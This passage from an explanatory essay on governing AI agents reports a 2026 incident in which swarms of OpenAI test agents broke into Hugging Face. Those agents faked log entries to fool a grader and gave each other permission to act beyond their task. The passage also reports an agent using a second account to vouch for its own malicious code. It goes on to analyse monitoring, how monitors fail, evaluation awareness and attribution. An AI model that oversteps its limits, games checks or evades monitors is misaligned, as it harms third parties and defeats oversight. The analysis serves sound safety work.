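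The figure of over 17,000 actions comes from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which gave it as the number of events in the attacker's log. The company later put it at about 17,600. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes the company as saying that the count starts on 9 July, two days before the agents got in. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed, so the figure measures how much the agents attempted, not how much damage they did. METR's team concentrated on the agents' messages and reasoning and took some technical details from the two companies, so its report doesn't independently confirm the number.

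METR's independence had limits. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions in advance and could remove non-public information. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It needed the access because three people couldn't read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days. They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents had carried out the attack. They caught the model making mistakes and often adopting the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

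The counts of agents and messages are probably about right, because they come largely from simple text searches. The findings about motives are less certain. The investigation did not cover how OpenAI handled the warnings, so OpenAI's own account is almost the only source on who saw which alert and what they decided.

### How the two companies found the connection

On 16 July Hugging Face thought that the attacker was using either a hosted model with its safeguards removed or an open model that had none. It apparently didn't consider that a developer's own test might have escaped. The agents evidently carried no identifier linking them to OpenAI. They had used Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed online, so tracing those credentials would have led to people who weren't involved. They had also stored files in a stranger's account at a third company.

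OpenAI's investigators came across the stranger's account while following up the alert of 19 July. The account's files included Hugging Face credentials, so on 20 July the investigators asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two, because it had found in its own investigation that the intruder had taken them. It had also found the same account and the network name of OpenAI's package store. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it made this request and learned that credentials had already been revoked.

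A match on the stolen credential alone would have been weak evidence, because many people can obtain the same credential, but combined with the account and the network name it was strong. But OpenAI was only looking because agents had gone on to attack its own systems. It then preserved the files, contacted Hugging Face and admitted what it had found, none of which an operator who wanted to stay hidden would have done. The network name might eventually have led Hugging Face to OpenAI anyway, though it isn't clear when Hugging Face found it.

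Hugging Face also relied on AI to analyse the attack. It first tried hosted models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model running on its own machines, and completed in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days.

After the operator was identified, it was still unclear which agent had done what. The agents used names on the board, and METR at first mistook one name, PHASEONE, for a stage of a project. On 13 July, one agent posted under another's name by mistake and set off an action that nobody wanted. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys for this. METR found one agent that acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

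### Copies, long runs and unread messages

Many of the copied agents had identical tasks, and some formed teams with their exact duplicates. The agent that started the main board was running short of budget when a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent handed over its notes, and the new one went on to coordinate hundreds of others. Stopping the first agent after the handover would have done little to stop its project.

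Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest, which bears on whether a threat to one instance would deter anything. They partly resemble the twins who are both content as long as either gets what she wants. But many of the agents who volunteered already believed they couldn't pass, so they had little to lose. Others did so only under pressure, and agents often overwrote one another's work. A court that treated all 700 as a single actor would overstate how united they were.

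Copies also complicated the clean-up. By 23 July OpenAI staff had reported that everything running on the main model's family was shut down, but six days later they found another version still in use.

The agents could run for days, so they worked through the weekend. According to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, about two thirds of the 17,600 actions took place on Saturday and Sunday. The agents took under 13 hours to get from one of Hugging Face's machines to administrator-level control across several clusters. Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this wasn't the case before.

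OpenAI also found that the longer an agent worked on a task, the more likely it was to probe its surroundings and join the message board. The exposure formula treats the harmful share of actions as fixed, but here that share seems to have risen as a run went on. Limiting the length of each run might therefore have reduced harm by a larger proportion than it reduced running time.

The attack lost most of its force at about 01:30 UTC on Sunday 12 July, when a large number of agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at once. METR doesn't know why but suspects that an outside process ended their runs. As far as anyone has disclosed, no person decided to stop them.

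In METR's view, the messages contributed the most because the agents together reached milestones that even a very long-running agent probably couldn't have reached alone. The messages weren't well hidden. The agents wrote them in clipped but readable English on a service that OpenAI hosted, and discussed the "swarm" openly in their reasoning. In the terms used for covert conduct, the board was recorded and traceable, but OpenAI wasn't reading it.

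The board also let agents get permission from each other instead of from OpenAI. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions didn't cover them. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The agents had rules for holds and vetoes, but one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object. METR describes an agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it, but over 90% of the agents already established on the board joined in.

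Some agents did conceal what they were doing. They believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they developed a way to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. METR found faked entries in about 7% of its transcripts, all of them apparently small tests, and saw no sign that the agents were trying to fool people. OpenAI's report says that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless the two describe different logs.

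### Ordinary failures

Much of what went wrong would be familiar to a security manager. Many test runs shared one credential for the package store. A team saw something alarming in May, but the leaders who needed to know apparently never heard about it. On-call staff had an alert but seem to have had no clear rule about when to stop a run. OpenAI has since promised to settle who makes that decision. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* quotes Stephen Casper of Harvard as saying that the test appeared "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well monitored".

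The test was also faulty. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of them were probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described agents hunting for the test's solutions. METR found that most of them had already worked out how to produce the required answers and were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked, in case it would disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check for cheating, so the agents could have submitted their answers on the first day and passed.

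The agents were wrong about the grader, but many of them recognised that Hugging Face was off limits. One reasoned that the user had authorised only the target server. So incompetence, which Kolt expects to cause most of the harm from AI agents, doesn't describe them very well. They were only trying to pass the test OpenAI had given them, so they weren't disloyal in the way a bribed buyer is either.

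I think the intrusion depended on ordinary failures in how the test was run, but those failures would have done far less harm with human testers. If the on-call staff had stopped the evaluation on 27 June and kept it stopped, the July intrusion would probably not have happened, and stopping it required no new technology. But OpenAI did fix several ordinary faults before 7 July, including the shared credential, and the agents got around the fixes within two days. A human tester who hit a blocked route might have tried a few others and given up. Thousands of agents were looking for another route, and only one had to find it, because that agent could tell the rest.

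### Whether the usual safeguards would have caught it

OpenAI says its customers' agents run with protections that the agents in the incident lacked. One is auto-review, in which a second model checks actions that need special permission and either blocks risky ones or asks the user about them. OpenAI later tested auto-review on records of the incident. In these experiments, which OpenAI calls preliminary, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested.

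The claim is believable because the agents' conduct was blatant, and one flag from auto-review could have ended the attack if somebody had taken it seriously. METR didn't test the claim, but thought the missing hacking filters, a separate safeguard, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

Still, the experiment used records of past behaviour that OpenAI already knew to be dangerous. OpenAI doesn't say how many runs it tested or how often auto-review flags harmless work, and people soon ignore a monitor that raises too many false alarms. The agents in those records also weren't trying to get past a reviewer. They might well have tried if there had been one, given how hard they worked to deceive a grader that wasn't checking.

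Staff also have to decide what to do when a monitor flags a problem. OpenAI says that the system it has since introduced to monitor agents' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That would have helped, but its staff had two weeks' warning on 27 June and let the evaluation run. The newer rule that staff must pause when in doubt is at least as important as the better monitor. Developers will also go on testing dangerous abilities with the filters off, so safeguards that work for customers only partly address accidents in testing.

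The incident is poor evidence of how the agents most firms use would behave, including whether they would form a swarm as these did. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to customers, so the behaviour wasn't confined to the research model. But OpenAI found that giving models the instructions and software used in its products could make them over a hundred times less likely to attack systems outside their task.

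According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped a test environment or faked results. The intrusion was therefore more than a freak event. But one case can't show how often such intrusions happen, and there is no count of uneventful runs to compare the incidents with. Nobody repeated the test with fewer agents, shorter runs or no message board, so it is a matter of judgement how much the number of agents, the length of the runs and the message board each contributed.

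The case probably also makes accountability look easier than it usually is. OpenAI had nearly complete transcripts, the money to investigate and a reputation to protect, and it published a detailed explanation within six weeks. Even so, Reuters reported that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents involving its agents only after outsiders made them public.

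## Monitoring: who or what can watch the agents

Outsiders sometimes learn of an agent's misconduct before its developer does, because each party sees a different part of what the agent does. Suppose a fraudster posing as the bathroom firm's valve supplier emails the firm's purchasing agent to say the supplier has changed banks. The agent updates the bank details and pays the next invoice, for $18,000, into the fraudster's account. Four organisations now each hold some evidence of the fraud, but none has enough to recognise it.

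### What each party can see

The vendor has a log of the model calls, including the fraudster's email and the agent's reasoning about it. Nothing in the log looks wrong, because suppliers do change banks. The firm can see the new bank details and the payment, but the agent's instructions allow both. The supplier knows it hasn't changed banks but sees only an overdue invoice. The receiving bank sees $18,000 arrive in an account opened last week and can't tell who should have received it.

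| Party | What it sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Calls to its model, usually with the full written reasoning | Calls to other vendors' models, and what happens after the agent acts |
| Operator | The agent's instructions, tools, credentials and accounts | Often the full reasoning, and what other firms' agents are doing |
| Affected service, such as a supplier or bank | The actions that reach it | The reasons for them, and what the agent does elsewhere |

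The vendor can easily read the agent's reasoning but would struggle to judge it, since it doesn't know the firm's suppliers. It may also decide not to look. Chan and colleagues note that whoever runs an AI system could keep everything users send it, but may choose not to in order to respect their privacy. A vendor also loses track of an agent whose operator switches between models, as MJ Rathbun's operator did.

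The operator knows its own business best, but it may see only part of an agent's reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models give customers a summary of their reasoning, whereas Anthropic can return the full text. An operator who monitors from summaries may miss suspicious reasoning that they leave out.

A service affected by an agent sees less of its activity than other monitors do, but it sees the actual effect. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a hacking test with Claude Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that one agent targeted real software developers and tried to get malicious code into a project. Two parties detected this without needing to read the agent's reasoning. AISI, the operator, discovered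 it when its security monitoring flagged an unusual network connection, and a GitHub user separately saw the agent's contribution and recognised it as malicious.

The traditional remedy for the bank-details fraud is to phone the supplier on a number the firm already has. The call works because it combines what the firm knows with what the supplier knows, and an agent could make it as well as a person could. But the two companies need an existing relationship. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that one organisation governs, agents from several organisations that share a set of rules, and agents on the open internet, where nobody is in charge. Organisations that share rules can agree on checks like the phone call. On the open internet, a firm may not know whom to phone. Some failures also arise between organisations, where no single organisation's controls cover them.

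### How an automated monitor works

People can't review everything a fleet of agents does, so most monitoring has to be automatic. It starts with a record of what each agent did, which can include the commands it ran and their results, the messages it sent, and its *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting.

A monitor then scores the record. A simple rule can flag every payment to a new account, while a language model can judge whether the reason for the payment makes sense. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models are now commonly used for this. The operator might give the model a description of forbidden conduct and ask it to rate how suspicious each action is from 0 to 100. Any score above a threshold, say 80, raises an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but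 also produces more false alarms.

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that an alert can trigger an automated safeguard or a human review. A monitor that scores a payment before it is made can block it, but has to be quick and slows the agent down. Reading the log afterwards allows a slower, more thorough check, but by then the $18,000 has been paid. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats after-the-fact monitoring and blocking as separate safeguards, which seems right, since only blocking prevents the flagged action.

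Who receives the alert also matters. Knight Capital's warning emails went to staff who generally didn't read them. An alert about the purchasing agent should go to someone who can stop the agent and loses nothing by doing so. That may rule out a purchasing director whose bonus depends on the savings.

### Three real alerts among 288 false ones

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if harm is rare. The fleet of 200 agents described earlier takes 288,000 actions a day. The earlier sums assumed a fault that made one action in a thousand harmful. On an ordinary day, the figure might be one in 100,000, or about three harmful actions. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones:

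- harmful actions: 288,000 ÷ 100,000 = 2.88
- true alerts: 2.88 × 90% = 2.6
- false alerts: about 288,000 × 0.1% = 288

So fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each can check a day's alerts in about two and a half hours. That takes far less time than having people read every action, but 30 seconds is probably too short to spot the bank-details fraud. At ten minutes per alert, the reviews take 48 hours of work a day, or six people working eight-hour shifts. These reviewers would also soon learn that nearly all alerts are false. For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 111,000.

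The same monitor is much more useful during a fault. If one action in a thousand becomes harmful, the fleet produces nearly 11 true alerts an hour on top of the usual 12 false ones. Someone who watched only the number of alerts, without opening any, would see it almost double within an hour. The count is therefore good for detecting a widespread fault but useless for detecting a single fraudulent payment.

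The usual way to reduce false alarms is staged review, in which a monitor that is cheap to run checks everything and a more thorough one checks only what the first has flagged. Suppose the fleet's second monitor has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently. It would pass on about 2.3 of the 2.6 true alerts each day and only 0.3 of the 288 false ones. A person would then get about 18 alerts a week, 16 of them real. But the share of harmful actions that reach a person would fall from 90% to 81%, because either monitor could miss one.

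*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic used staged review to search roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. The first stage scanned the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, about 2%. In the second stage, Claude read the flagged transcripts. The search found four incidents and nothing else as serious.

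This is good evidence that staging makes a very large search possible, but weaker evidence that the search missed nothing, because Anthropic already knew about all four incidents. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three. It missed the fourth because it left out a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have had internet access. A better scoring model would not have helped, since it would never have received those transcripts. The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August, so this kind of search is better for finding out what happened than for stopping it.

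### Whether copies can check one another

The second monitor in the fleet example helped so much because its mistakes had nothing to do with the first one's. That is unlikely if both run on the same model. Suppose each of two monitors misses a share *m* of harmful actions, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The share that both miss is then:

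m² + ρm(1 − m)

The m² is what two independent monitors would miss, and the rest is what they miss because they are alike. If each monitor misses 10%, both miss 1% when they are independent, 5.5% at a correlation of 0.5, and 10% when they are identical. The formula also works for false alarms. For the fleet, the results look like this:

| Correlation between the monitors' errors | Harmful actions both miss in a year | False alarms both raise in a day |
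|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 58 | 144 |
| 1 | 105 | 288 |

At a correlation of 0.5, staged review leaves 144 false alarms a day instead of almost none. At a correlation of 1, the second monitor adds cost without improving the results.

Researchers have measured how alike different models' mistakes are, though mostly on exam-style questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) tested whether models made the same mistakes more often than chance would predict, given their accuracy. It found that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves, and that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models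 had more closely correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

The 60% can't go into the formula as ρ, because it measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often they are wrong together. Exam questions also don't closely resemble fraudulent payments, and the models in both papers are now old. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that two monitors are independent just because they have different brand names.

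This weakens *separation of duties*, a very old control under which no single employee can both order goods and approve the payment for them. A dishonest buyer needs the help of a colleague, who might refuse or report it, and a colleague with different experience may catch an honest mistake. If the bathroom firm has one agent place orders and another approve invoices, it formally satisfies the rule. But if both agents run on the same model, a forged invoice that fools one may well fool the other.

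Two accounts may belong to the same agent. In the AISI test, the Mythos 5 agent created a second account and used it to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for its own malicious code.

A copy can still catch a fault that comes from one instance's memory, but it is much less likely to notice one in the weights or instructions they share. Törnberg recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each one's judgement before it sees the others'. For a small firm, the cheapest independent check is probably a crude rule, such as holding all payments for a day after a supplier's bank details change. Such a rule will make many mistakes, but for different reasons than the model does.

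### When every agent leaves it to another

Agents can also fail to check one another because none of them treats checking as its job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine built on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, so no program could meet both targets, and each one showed how the agent or team that wrote it had traded patients' safety against money.

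In the teams, a manager agent divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a coding agent. The researchers ran each arrangement about thirty times on each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the other two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gaps ranged from 3 to 17 points, and Mythos Preview had the smallest. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

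Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program didn't reliably help either. A group chat was also unreliable, though it helped somewhat with two of the models on the sepsis task. The best single change to the team was to make one coding agent the safety lead, with permission to alter any file. Results varied across models, and were most reliable when the manager also wrote a safety specification for everyone.

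Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, psychologists' term for people in a group each doing less about a problem because others could deal with it. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, so they less often discovered that it was missing patients. When they did, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. The difference fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. The same adjustment reduced the safety lead's advantage over an ordinary team from 26 points to 6.

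This also suggests why discussion wasn't enough. A group chat gives agents somewhere to mention a problem, but it doesn't make any of them responsible for looking for one. The lead had that job and could fix what it found without asking whoever wrote the faulty part. The written specification seems to have worked differently. It gave a 15-point advantage that hardly changed when the researchers accounted for testing and fixing, so it probably just made the agents more cautious in their own parts of the work.

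The evidence that a lead helps is stronger than the evidence for why it helps. The researchers had a model read the transcripts to identify which agents had tested and fixed things, and they told it beforehand how each run had turned out. It had to support its answers with quotations, but knowing the result may still have made it more likely to see neglect in the bad runs. On the news task, testing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the models used as agents. All the agents were also versions of Claude.

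If the bathroom firm used separate agents for ordering, checking invoices and paying, it would have good reason to make one of them responsible for checking that the whole transaction made sense, with the power to hold a payment. But if that agent ran on the same model as the others, it would still miss the kinds of errors they miss, even though it checked more carefully.

### Conduct that nobody observes

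Nobody can check everything, so monitoring usually assumes that observed behaviour resembles unobserved behaviour. Auditors of human work make this more likely by choosing samples at random and without warning. A buyer who doesn't know which invoices the auditor will ask for has to keep all of them in order. Testing a model before its release is more like an announced inspection, because models have become good at recognising when they are being tested.

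UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2 using tools that read a model's internal states, and found that in 43% of audit transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The share for three earlier models was 32% to 36%. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic did not estimate how much this changed the model's behaviour, or whether the change was for better or worse.

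The 96% figure means that good behaviour in such a test is weaker evidence of how the model behaves in real use, because researchers have very few cases in which it wasn't thinking about tests. It doesn't mean that the model was pretending 96% of the time, since a model can consider that it is in a test and still do what it would have done anyway.

Awareness of being tested can also make an agent behave worse. In the July incident, the agent reasoned that GitHub was probably real but apparently concluded that the developers it was targeting were part of the exercise. If it believed that no real person could get hurt, it had less reason to hold back. Tests make such an agent look more dangerous than it usually is, but it could do serious damage if it made the same mistake at work.

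According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better during the investigation of the incident. One explanation is better training, and the other is that the models realised they were being tested. Customers should see the improvement too if it came from training, but they may not if it came from test awareness. The test results alone can't show which explanation is right.

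Redwood Research argues that if models can often detect an audit and hide their aims during it, audits shouldn't be expected to catch even a model that consistently works against its developers. It suggests measuring how well models do both, and using the results to decide how far to trust an audit. By that standard, a clean audit is weaker evidence about strong models, the ones people most want reassurance about, than about weak ones.

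Random checks on live work largely avoid this problem, because the purchasing agent can't easily tell which of its orders somebody will read. If it behaves as though somebody will read them all, that is better still. The danger is that an agent may behave differently when it can tell that its actions aren't logged. If the firm records the agent's emails but not its phone calls, and the agent's instructions make this clear, a sample of the emails may reveal very little about the calls.

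### How long written reasoning will stay useful

Reading an agent's chain of thought seems to offer a way round this, because it may reveal that the agent thinks it is in a test or intends something its actions don't yet show. But Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, argue that the method works only under five conditions:

1. The model has to write out its reasoning in order to do difficult tasks.
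2. People can read what it writes.
3. The text reflects the computation that produced the action.
4. The monitor recognises harmful intentions in the text.
5. The text reveals more than the actions alone would.

The first condition is already weakening. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use the model's chain of thought, and said the model could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its reasoning was still readable and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Taylor and colleagues report that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. Researchers have also found that models can sometimes evade monitors that read their reasoning.

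Davies and Bearman want developers to publish one measurement for each condition, partly so that a decline would do some damage to the developer's reputation. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published some of the five measurements but not all. Publication is useful because outsiders would not otherwise have known about Astra's decline. But Davies and Bearman acknowledge that OpenAI released Astra anyway, so embarrassment was evidently not enough to prevent the decline.

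An operator who relies on reading an agent's reasoning should therefore expect to lose some of their ability to do so when the model changes, perhaps without noticing. Monitors that check only actions don't have this weakness. For example, a rule that holds payments to new bank accounts works equally well whether the agent wrote a page of reasoning or none. But these monitors are worse at recognising a plan before the agent acts on it, and reading the reasoning seems to be the best method now available for that.

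### Who watches the monitors

Developers run most of the monitoring that matters for advanced models, and they have some reason not to publicise what it misses. Outside testers can help, but they can make mistakes too. AISI's July incident happened during its own test. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that in several other cases that summer, the outside testing firm Irregular had mistakenly given models internet access. AISI published an account of its failure and paused its riskiest hacking tests. It added real-time monitoring before resuming them, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

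Since 2026, some evaluators have worked inside AI developers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) compares them to the inspectors who work on site at banks and nuclear plants. An outsider who can only send prompts to a model can't tell whether the developer reads its monitoring alerts. In the first such assessment, in March 2026, one person from METR spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about.

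A second review shows how much the terms matter. METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring in July and August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two evaluators found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, which the evaluators could not then disclose independently. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. Readers of the summary could therefore learn that the monitoring had been faulty, but not how badly or whether it still was.

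Anthropic's later arrangement is better in this respect. In October it gave six METR staff access close to that of its own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of its models' architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, which is valuable because it lets readers tell whether Anthropic removed a trade secret or something embarrassing. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. Those in the lowest of its three tiers, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need its approval to publish.

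OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training.

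Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let it place six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

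That last restriction could matter a good deal. Much of what went wrong in the July intrusion was that people who knew about a problem didn't pass it on, and an evaluator would most likely learn of such a problem by talking to people. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that assessors can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved and that none can read its internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Employees can be mistaken and companies have legitimate secrets, but assessors are less likely to hear about problems the company hasn't noticed if it chooses which employees they may speak to freely.

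Developers also decide which evaluators to invite and whether to invite them back. Anthropic says that evaluators should be financially and operationally independent of the company they assess. But even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer depends on it for access, and may hesitate to publish something that could end that access. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They also recommend that evaluators take serious or unresolved concerns to the company's board, and in the worst cases to a government body. Without a way to escalate concerns, an embedded evaluator can observe a developer's agents and describe problems with them, but has no power to make anyone stop them.

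## Attribution: tracing an action to the person or organisation behind it

*Attribution* means linking an action to the agent instance that took it and to the operator behind that instance. It establishes thin identity. An evaluator who works inside an AI developer knows whose agents are under review, but the people an agent harms often don't know whose agent it was. Suppose an agent emails a valve maker an order on behalf of the bathroom firm, and the valve maker ships 2,000 valves, worth $30,000, to a rented warehouse. Nobody pays, and the firm says it never ordered them. Without attribution, the valve maker doesn't know who owes it the money.

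### Four links

To find out who is behind the order, the valve maker has to establish four links:

1. Action to instance: which running copy of which agent sent the order?
2. Instance to account: which account did that copy run on?
3. Account to operator: who controlled the account at the time?
4. Operator to authority: who gave permission to buy things, and did it cover this order?

Different parties hold the evidence for each link between an action and the party behind it. The email provider knows where the message came from, the vendor knows which account made the model calls, a bank may know who paid for the account, and the firm's own files show who is authorised to buy valves. A mistake about any link can lead the valve maker to pursue the wrong party. If investigators are 95% sure of each link and their errors are independent, they can be only about 81% sure that all four are correct.

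If a thief has stolen the firm's account, the link from account to operator fails. The vendor's log correctly shows which instance wrote the order and that it ran on the firm's account, but the firm wasn't controlling it. This failure is especially dangerous because the trail seems complete and leads to a real company, much as the credentials used against Hugging Face would have led to people who had nothing to do with the attack.

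A chain of sub-agents usually breaks the link between an action and whoever authorised it. The firm's agent might ask a sourcing service's agent to find valves, and that agent might start another to place the order. The valve maker can trace the order to the sourcing service, but not to the firm, unless somebody recorded the original request. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log with this gap, which shows that one agent called an outside service but not that another agent had given it the task.

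When someone self-hosts a model by downloading it and running it at home, no vendor has an account linking the instance to them or a log of what the model did. The valve maker would have to start tracing the person from the webmail account, the internet connection or the warehouse.

### Identifiers for instances

Attaching the information to the agent before anything goes wrong can make these links easier to establish. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of a system, comparable to the tail number on an aircraft. The ID has a unique identifier, with one part for the system and another for the instance, and it carries or links to other information. The paper suggests starting with the system's documentation, a list of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that started this one or were started by it.

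For sub-agents, the most useful part of an ID is the record of which agent started them. Chan and colleagues imagine a user who tells an agent to run a telephone scam. The agent starts several sub-agents, some with other vendors, and the telephone company records each one's ID with its calls. When victims complain, the police can trace a call to a sub-agent, then to the agent that started it, and then to the user. The police could also trace the sub-agents' internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time in this case. The IDs wouldn't help if the user chose a vendor that doesn't issue them, unless the telephone company refused to connect agents without one.

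Chan and colleagues would let an instance that someone saves and reloads keep its ID, because its past still helps to explain its behaviour. If a conversation splits into two branches, each would get its own ID with a link to their common ancestor. Two instances that an engineer starts from one saved memory would therefore be distinct but visibly related. A user can break that link by pasting the old conversation into a new session, and the vendor would have to compare what its users write to detect this.

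An ID is also useless if anyone can copy it. The usual protection is a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with a matching public key. The signature has to cover each message as well as the ID, or a fraudster could take a genuine ID from one agent and attach it to another.

### One purchase with a delegated credential

An identifier shows which agent is acting, but not whether it may spend the firm's money. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, add a signed record of who delegated what. Their design extends OAuth 2.0, the standard that already lets people give a calendar app access to their airline bookings without handing over a password. A purchase by the bathroom firm might go like this:

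1. The purchasing director logs in to an identity provider, a service that checks who people are. It issues a signed token that identifies the director.
2. The director registers the agent with the provider, and the agent gets a token of its own.
3. The director signs a third token, the delegation. It refers to the other two and lets the agent spend up to $4,000 on valves until 17:00 on Friday.
4. On Wednesday the agent orders 200 valves for $3,000 and sends the tokens with the order.
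5. The valve maker's software checks the signatures, the expiry date, the limit and whether the director has withdrawn the permission. It accepts the order and files the tokens with it.

If the firm later denies placing the order, the valve maker can show that the director's key approved purchases of this kind. If the valve maker had required such a credential for the 2,000 valves, it would have rejected that order before shipping anything. The credential also lets the valve maker enforce the spending limit. If the director had only told the agent in writing to stay under $4,000, a misleading email might have led the agent to spend more. South and colleagues consider instructions in ordinary language too unreliable to be the only control. They suggest that a model translate such instructions into precise rules for a person to check.

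Copying can defeat the limit, though. Forty instances could show the same credential to forty suppliers, and each supplier would see a $3,000 order within the limit, although the orders totalled $120,000. Somebody has to keep a running total, and the bank is probably best placed to do it. The signatures also can't show that an order was sensible, so every check would still succeed if a fraudster tricked the agent into buying 200 valves the firm doesn't need.

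### Signed web requests and registries

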